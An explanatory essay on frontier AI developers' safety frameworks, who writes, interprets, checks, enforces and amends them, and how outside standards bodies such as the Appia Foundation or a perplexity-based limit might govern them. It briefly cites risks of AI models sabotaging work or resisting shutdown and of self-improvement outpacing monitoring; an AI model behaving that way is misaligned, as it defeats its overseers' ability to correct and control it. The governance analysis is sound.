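# Third-party standard-setting bodies for AI safety: what changes when a company's safety standard is governed from outside

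## What a company safety standard is, and which powers over it can leave the firm

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities of its models it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Most of the firms that publish one are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with a framework. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework of some kind, but the content still comes mostly from the company.

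Each company also interprets its own safety standard in hard cases, checks its own conduct against it and rewrites it when it sees fit. Makers of aircraft or medicines have much less freedom. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning an industry body that would take over part of this work. How much such a body could change depends on which jobs it gets.

### What the frameworks contain

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three start from capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, measured or judged, at which the developer must add safeguards.

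OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each field has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and "Critical" if it makes an unprecedented kind of harm possible. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

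Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. The first two concern AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new one. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily enough, and that are capable enough of subterfuge, to make sabotage by the system plausible. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

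Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They mark the point where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds a set of lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, which start a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical one, according to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

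A company needs a way to test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model and sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, its staff can order a "deep dive", which may involve expert attackers probing the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluator. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it than the testers did. Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance. Since October 2024 it has asked its staff to argue affirmatively for where a model stands relative to its thresholds, because, it says, its best tests change too often to write into a policy.

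A company safety standard also sets out safeguards. Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections: classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own.

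The last element is a decision rule, and the companies differ most on this element. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, the duty begins during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate protection would be. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that, at certain capability levels, the company now reviews a safety case before large internal roll-outs as well as before outside release.

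Anthropic's rule is the loosest of the three in form. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the analysis is adequate and what to do as a result. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

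### Five powers over the text

Someone has to write a framework, interpret it, check whether the company complies, impose consequences if it does not, and amend the framework when it no longer fits. These powers are separate, so an outside body could hold any one of them while the firm kept the other four.

Whoever writes a safety standard decides which dangers it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the matter through usage policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a version of its framework that covered "harmful manipulation", meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the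 same risk, and neither needed anyone else's agreement.

The power to interpret a standard becomes important when a model lands near a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A firm does not always use this power in its own favour. The Critical ratings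 brought OpenAI extra duties, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it had ruled that its policy did not require one. But in each case, the company bound by the ruling was also the one that made and announced it.

A small episode from 2024 shows how checking compliance overlaps with the other powers over a standard. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not rush. These decisions may have been sensible, but the same company found the breach, assessed it and changed the rule it had broken.

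Outsiders have since begun to do some of the checking. Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible. Apollo may publish its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can publish what employees told it only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo has its own proof. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to bring in embedded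 evaluators, outside assessors with standing access to the company who would see what an employee sees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that pledge.

Under the frameworks themselves, outsiders have less power to impose consequences than any other power over the standard, and outside penalties have to come from the law. At Anthropic, an employee can report a suspected breach, the company investigates, and the board hears about serious cases. OpenAI has a comparable procedure. The most serious consequence so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused parts of its development work for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as the company's first such pause over safety. OpenAI itself imposed the pause and decided when to end it.

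The remaining power is the power to amend the standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024.

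| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The company | The company | The company |
| Interpreting | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Safety Advisory Group (senior staff) advises; leadership decides | The company, through internal review of safety cases |
| Checking compliance | The company; a third party reviews procedure about once a year | The company; four outside assessors on chosen questions since November 2026 | The company; outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
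| Imposing consequences | Management and board | Management, under a board committee | The company |
| Amending | Board, after consulting the Trust | The company | The company |

### How an electric kettle gets its safety mark

Other industries have long split up these powers. For electric kettles, for example, a committee of engineers, many of them from manufacturers, agrees on how hot the handle may get, how well the insulation must keep current away from the user and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. The result is a standard, meaning a written set of requirements that applies to more than one organisation and that people check the same way each time. The committee's parent organisation is called a standard-setting body.

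Conformity assessment is any procedure for finding out whether a kettle meets the standard. The manufacturer might test a sample in its own workshop or send one to a laboratory. An inspector with no ties to the manufacturer might also visit the factory for an audit, comparing its records and production line with stated criteria. Certification is an outside body's formal declaration that the kettle meets the standard, and it usually allows the manufacturer to print the certifier's mark on the base. Someone must also check the laboratory or certifier, and accreditation is official recognition that it is competent and impartial.

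An AI developer's framework has no counterpart to most of this. It covers one firm, so it is not yet a standard in the kettle-maker's sense, and no accredited body certifies that a developer meets it. The difference is clearest when a rule becomes inconvenient. A kettle manufacturer, unlike an AI developer, cannot drop the boil-dry test on its own because a rival's kettle is cheaper. It can argue against the test in the committee, where competitors and laboratories will respond.

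A kettle is also easier to test than an AI model. A technician can boil a kettle dry in a few minutes and see what happens, but there is no settled test for whether a model would let a novice build a biological weapon. Developers base part of their case for keeping control of their own standards on this difficulty, and Anthropic gave it as a main reason for the largest revision so far of any of the three frameworks.

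### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy centred on a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic had specified the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, to fill in as it learned more. It activated the third level in May 2025.

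Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split it into two parts. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what others do. The second describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company says it cannot commit to following this part unilaterally.

Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures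 match theirs. Neither duty covers a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, the situation that most worries people who write about AI races. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing the new version. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but unclear thresholds were not persuasive. The second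 reason was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate in the United States had turned towards competitiveness. The third was that one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, whose highest level of security for model weights is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. The report called that level "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

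Anthropic could have kept the old promise in name by making the levels it had left blank easy to meet. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The underlying argument was about collective action. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

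In exchange, the public got more information. This version introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The company also promised to say when it believes a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no better.

The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses", which is close to the main objection. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is when competitors are close behind. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition in 2026 was no surprise. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, with a responsible developer pausing while others pressed on, had "not yet arisen". So the company withdrew the commitment before ever having to pause under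 it. Employees, customers and legislators who had relied on the old text had no vote on the change, and they have no more power over the new text.

Anthropic's argument about collective action is serious. A pause by one company could well leave total risk unchanged or higher, and an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a pledge it privately expects to break. But this argument supports a rule that binds all developers, not letting a company that stands to lose from the rule decide when it has become unreasonable. An outside body might have granted Anthropic the same relief, but it could have heard objections first and considered whether a narrower change would be enough, such as keeping the pledge at the levels Anthropic had already shown it could meet.

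Later amendments were smaller and drew less notice, but one affects when Anthropic must seek outside review. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, so the definition of "highly capable" affects when the duty applies. In July 2026 Anthropic revised that definition to exclude a case that had been unclear, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. The exclusion is reasonable because the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration, but it may delay the duty to seek review. However, a change made in April lets the Trust ask for an external review at any time and approve the reviewer.

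OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update was finished. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's first warning about the model, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. Under the old text, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI itself would decide when the halt ended.

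### What it would take to be accountable

Developers often describe their frameworks as a form of accountability, a term that needs a definition we can test against cases like these. Mark Bovens proposed one in 2007 that is now standard in public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

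Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy change well. It published its reasons at length, admitted which of its hopes had failed and kept the earlier versions online for comparison. The weakness was in who could hold it to account. Journalists and researchers could question and condemn the change, but Anthropic did not have to answer them, and the policy attached no consequences to their judgment. The board could have refused its approval, but it governs the company whose conduct was at issue. The Trust is closer to independent, but it has only a right to be consulted on amendments and cannot veto them.

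Bovens's definition also explains why publishing more does not by itself make a company more accountable. A Risk Report gives a forum information to use, but it does not create a forum or give one power over the next release.

Anthropic writes in its current policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until governments arrange this, Anthropic suggests, standard-setting organisations and auditors could review the arguments and hold developers to a high standard by voluntary agreement. They would need a shared written standard to apply, but each developer currently has its own.

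## How a company's own text becomes a shared standard

A committee that wanted one safety standard for every frontier developer would probably start from the developers' existing frameworks. It would have to compare them, define their common terms, turn phrases that call for judgement into requirements an outsider can check, and specify what evidence counts. The companies would also have to give up some of their rights over the text. Payment card companies and software firms have done most of this with their security rules, and AI developers have begun the early parts.

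### Comparing the frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. A drafting committee would need this kind of comparison. The main standards in the comparison are ISO 31000, for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI. They come from ISO and IEC, formal international bodies whose committees work by consensus.

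The five frameworks have a similar overall structure, but their details are harder to merge. OpenAI has two thresholds in each field, while Amazon, which the memo mentions in passing, has one. Most companies set thresholds by what a model can do, but Meta sometimes sets them by the outcome it wants to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether tiers match even within a single framework, such as whether "High" in cybersecurity means about as much risk as "High" in biology.

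Companies also differ on which dangers their frameworks cover. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta's list is almost the same but leaves out "measurable". A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for could therefore fall under Meta's framework but not OpenAI's. If the committee kept the "measurable" requirement, its standard would be easier to check but would cover fewer dangers.

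Such a comparison goes out of date quickly. Anthropic has already replaced the version that the Oxford group read, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. ISO reviews its standards every five years. The committee would have to work from a specific edition of each company's framework and accept that the companies might revise them before it finished.

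### Agreeing on terms

The first word to settle is "risk", which existing standards define differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues found that most company frameworks do not define the word. OpenAI refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline.

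The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose five developers release similar models within a few months, and together the models make a certain kind of attack twice as likely. If each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the other four, each can truthfully report that it added almost nothing. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. A shared standard would also need a fixed date, or the permitted level of danger would rise with every release.

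The word "evaluation" also causes confusion, because AI companies use it for a test of a model. In ISO's vocabulary, testing is part of risk analysis, and risk evaluation is the later step of comparing the results with set criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. An engineer who reports that the evaluation is complete may mean only that the tests are finished, while an auditor trained on ISO standards understands that someone has decided whether the risk is acceptable.

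### What the Oxford group found missing

The largest gap is in linking a threshold to the likelihood of harm. In aviation, the accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI companies instead describe a scenario in words. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the companies seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did, how a test score translates into likelihood and severity, or how they combine results from several tests. Anthropic was one of the most explicit, having modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The standards also require a company to give risk management enough staff and money, which most of the frameworks leave vague or omit.

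The existing standards also have gaps. They were written for AI systems with a particular use, whereas a frontier model has no single use to assess. The companies' frameworks contain measures that the general standards mostly lack: early-warning tests that trigger a deeper study, stress tests by outsiders, channels for reporting serious incidents, and safeguards such as releasing a model in stages. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that a future standard keeps the companies' specific measures and adds the duty to justify and record each decision.

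Their evidence is about documents. They acknowledge at several points that a company may do a good deal internally that its framework does not mention, so the memo is a better guide to what an outsider could check than to how safe each company is. Several of the authors also work for bodies that promote or develop standards, including the Standards Council of Canada, but any reader can confirm the particular omissions by reading the frameworks.

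A committee could not fix all of these requirements by borrowing aviation's methods. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail because they have long records of past failures, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. For now, a testable requirement has to measure a proxy for the danger, usually what a model can do.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is an example of company text that needs rewriting before it can serve as a shared standard. A model meets the threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the baseline for comparison is someone with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that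 this doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

The problem extends beyond biology. In September 2026, OpenAI explained its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in plain words, but it still relied on the phrase "many well-protected systems" without giving a number for "many" or a test for "well-protected".

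An outsider could check a requirement like the following one. The numbers are invented for illustration.

> Before release, the developer shall apply High safeguards to a model unless a controlled trial shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model raises novices' success rate on the reference tasks by less than 10 percentage points. Participants shall hold a first degree in biology or chemistry and have no research experience. The comparison group shall use only search engines, textbooks and papers available in 2021. An outside assessor shall choose harmless substitutes for real tasks as the reference tasks and keep them secret from the developer until the trial ends. The model shall run without its safety filters.

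| OpenAI's wording | Replacement | Discretion OpenAI loses | Nuance the clause loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful" assistance | A gain of 10 points or more, or failure to rule one out | Deciding whether a measured gain matters | A small gain may matter more when the weapon is deadlier |
| "Novice" | A first degree and no research experience | Choosing whom to recruit | Skilled amateurs, and groups that pool their knowledge |
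| Tools available in 2021 | A fixed list of sources | Choosing what the comparison group may use | Other tools that a determined novice could have found in 2021 |
| "Enables them to create" | Success on secret reference tasks | Choosing which tests count | Steps in the process that no harmless task can imitate |

The confidence level determines how strong the evidence must be before a developer can go without the safeguards. Suppose 15 per cent of participants succeed with the model and 10 per cent without it, a gain of 5 points. With 100 people in each group, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 14 points. The developer has not shown that the gain is below 10, so it must apply the safeguards. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end is about 9.6 points, and the developer does not have to apply them. Under the present text, OpenAI's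 own staff would decide how to interpret the smaller trial.

Recruiting 800 people takes time, and Anthropic has already complained that stronger models come out before long laboratory trials end. Many developers would therefore skip the trial and apply the safeguards. That would be a good result if the safeguards impose little burden, but a bad one if they block legitimate research, so the committee would have to consider the harm from caution as well as from mistakes.

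The 10-point threshold also exempts a model that raises the success rate by 9 points from the duty, although such a model could help a large number of people if millions use it. The word "meaningful" let OpenAI choose whether to consider the number of users, and no outsider could have proved that ignoring it was wrong.

Under a rule tied to a single score, OpenAI could not have counted the expert assessments that contributed to its August warning about Astra. A committee could allow for such warnings by making the trial a minimum and requiring safeguards whenever either the trial or a panel of outside experts gives cause for concern. The standard would then include judgement again, exercised by the outside experts instead of the company.

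### Naming the evidence

An assessor can check a requirement only if they know what to ask for. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what reports on frontier tests increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the software used to run the test, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Leaving any of these out could mislead the assessor. For example, a model tested without internet access may look weaker than the one customers get, and a tester who spends an afternoon on prompts will find less than one who spends a month.

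For the biology clause, the assessor would also need a trial plan fixed in advance, so that nobody could change the measure of success after seeing the data. The developer would have to show that it released the same version used in the trial, or explain why the differences did not matter. ISO 14971 similarly requires a manufacturer that reuses an older device's risk analysis to systematically assess how the differences between the devices could affect the hazards. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI companies do this when they rely on results from an earlier model.

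Producing evidence costs money, so each company has a financial interest in how the standard is worded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that already pays for such monitoring has a commercial reason to want records from it made compulsory, because its rivals would then have to pay too. A company without it has a commercial reason to oppose that requirement. Either might be right about safety, but the other members should know what each stands to gain.

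### Giving up copyright and the last word

A company owns the copyright in its framework, so a committee generally needs permission to publish an altered version. Standards groups usually get this permission through a contributor agreement, in which participants let the group use and change what they contribute. For example, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published its first draft under such an agreement in August 2025, as W3C (2025) announced.

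Patents need separate treatment because, if a standard required a monitoring method that one developer had patented, that developer could charge its rivals for complying. The *Community Specification*, a set of template documents for groups that write specifications, limits each contributor's patent commitment to the written scope of the group's work. A company's lawyers will therefore care about the scope statement before its engineers write any requirements.

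Editorial control is harder to give up than copyright. A company could license every word of its framework and still run the standard if its employees chaired the standards group and every change needed their consent. The company has given up control only when the group can adopt a requirement over the company's objection and the company cannot delete one by itself. Even then, the company can keep amending its own framework, so the shared standard constrains it only as long as the company is required to follow it.

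### Three sets of security rules that left their owners

In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had its own security programme for businesses that handled card payments. A shop that accepted several kinds of card had to follow several sets of rules for protecting card numbers. The companies combined these rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in December 2004, and founded a council to maintain it in 2006.

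Much of PCI DSS looks like the rewritten biology clause. For example, a business must install critical security patches within one month of release, and the standard includes procedures for an assessor to test each requirement. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, a business can also meet the aim of most requirements in its own way if it documents its method and an assessor tests it. This option restores some of the flexibility that exact wording removes, and a frontier AI standard could include it too.

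The card companies kept control of enforcement when they transferred the standard to the council. The council writes the standard and qualifies the assessors, but the card companies set the penalties and apply them through the banks that process merchants' payments. A merchant that persistently fails to comply can lose the ability to take cards. This worked for the card companies because the rules mostly bound other businesses, which needed access to their networks. AI developers would be writing rules for themselves, and none of them controls a network that the others depend on.

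Google's transfer of its software security rules was more complete. It had long checked that the programs running on its servers came from reviewed source code, and in 2021 it published a public version of its rules, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project, and people from several companies edit it. The early draft had four levels of protection, but in version 1.0, published in 2023, the editors defined three levels for building software and postponed the fourth, which had contained the strictest requirements. A shared standard that firms can adopt now may therefore require less than the company text it grew from, although Google can still do more internally.

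The third case also began at Google, which published its Secure AI Framework in 2023 as a guide to protecting AI systems from attack. The following year Google and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. In 2025 Google gave the coalition the data behind its map of AI security risks and the controls that address them. The coalition's members can now revise this material without Google's approval. It lists risks and controls, which helps a company see what it may have overlooked, but an assessor would need a further set of requirements to fail a company.

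All three cases concern security against attackers, where a company's interest mostly matches the public's. A capability threshold, by contrast, can oblige a developer to hold back its best product. The precedents show that competitors can share a text, but they offer much less evidence about whether they will accept one that requires them to withhold a release.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum does most of the early work of comparing AI developers' safety frameworks and developing a shared vocabulary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In November 2024 it published a brief on the components of a safety framework, and in April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on the same subject. Relying on the forum's work, Ziosi and colleagues observe that the frameworks have become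 similar in outline but still differ in terms and practice.

Through the forum, staff at rival companies can compare how they run a biology test or decide that a safeguard is strong enough. A standard written without that experience could easily require a test that does not work. But the forum's members are the companies whose practice it describes, and it has no power to make them follow its advice. Its guidance can serve as a starting point for a standard, though someone else would have to turn it into requirements that a member could fail to meet.

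### The Appia Foundation

A newer body, the Appia Foundation, has taken on the conversion. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects, announced it on 17 June 2026. It will write specifications for checking AI systems against existing standards. Its thirteen initial members include the frontier model developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. The other members are the industrial and payments companies Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens; the chip designer Arm; Nemko and Naaia, which work on testing and compliance; and Armilla AI, which insures AI systems.

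The Appia Foundation's members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, and a steering committee takes decisions such as whether Appia should run its own assessment schemes. The foundation also plans an advisory board where academics, governments and civil society would give their views on the members' drafts but would not vote. The lack of a vote matters because most members will either face assessments under the specifications or earn money from them.

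Appia plans a Requirements and Guidance layer, which will set out what a system must satisfy, and an Assessment Enablement layer, which will set out how to check whether it does. These correspond to the two hardest parts of the biology example, writing the requirement and naming the evidence.

The specifications will also be modular. Suppose a hospital supplier builds a program on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would show that the model meets the parts that apply to models, and the supplier could rely on that evidence and test only what it had added. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through." It would save a great deal of repeated work, and it suits an industry in which thousands of products depend on a few models. But any error in the specification for models would also affect the products built on them. If its requirements on dangerous abilities were too weak, for example, every supplier using those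 models could hold valid evidence and still have an unsafe product.

When Appia launched, it had a white paper, and its members were still drafting the specifications. Conformity with the specifications will be "a technical result, not a legal status", so a developer that meets them may still be breaking the law.

Appia's contribution to frontier safety is also uncertain because it sets out to translate existing standards into checkable criteria, and the Oxford comparison found that those standards contain little about frontier models. For example, no ISO clause covers models that help novices make weapons. OpenAI hopes Appia will turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into specifications, whereas Siemens wants to show that AI in factories and railways deserves trust. Both aims are reasonable, but only OpenAI's would require Appia to write new thresholds, and the other members have less reason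 to spend their time on them.

### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an industry standard that would avoid much of the argument over wording. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026, he calls for a first limit on development, measured by a number that all companies can track. Developers would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit.

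The number he has in mind is based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Call the probability it gave to the token that actually came p. Over a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

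perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

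OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and the model that solved those problems. A limit based on this score would have to be precise, because small differences in the score correspond to large differences in ability.

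Perplexity has several advantages over capability tests. Most tests become too easy for models within a few years, but developers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-2. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. They can track perplexity during training and stop at a set limit. Perplexity also improves on a limit on computing power, because a developer that found a more efficient way to train could stay under a computing limit and still build a much stronger model. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could start improving training methods faster than monitoring can improve.

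Pachocki lists several weaknesses of perplexity, the most serious being that it misses progress made after the initial training. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built in that time, including its first reasoning models. Perplexity could therefore be one part of a limit, but the limit would also have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, which he does not name.

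Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. One model might split a 12-byte passage into three tokens and give each a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole passage a probability of 1/64, so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Measuring bits per byte removes this difference. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits of information, so over 12 bytes both models score 0.5 bits per byte.

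Microsoft has already tried a comparison. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because Microsoft splits text the same way and OpenAI gave it permission to use the data. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider use. That would correct for differences in how companies split text into tokens, but scores would still depend on which text is used. A company that trains heavily on code would do well on a test made of code, and a company whose training data included the test itself would get an excellent but meaningless score. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the measurement.

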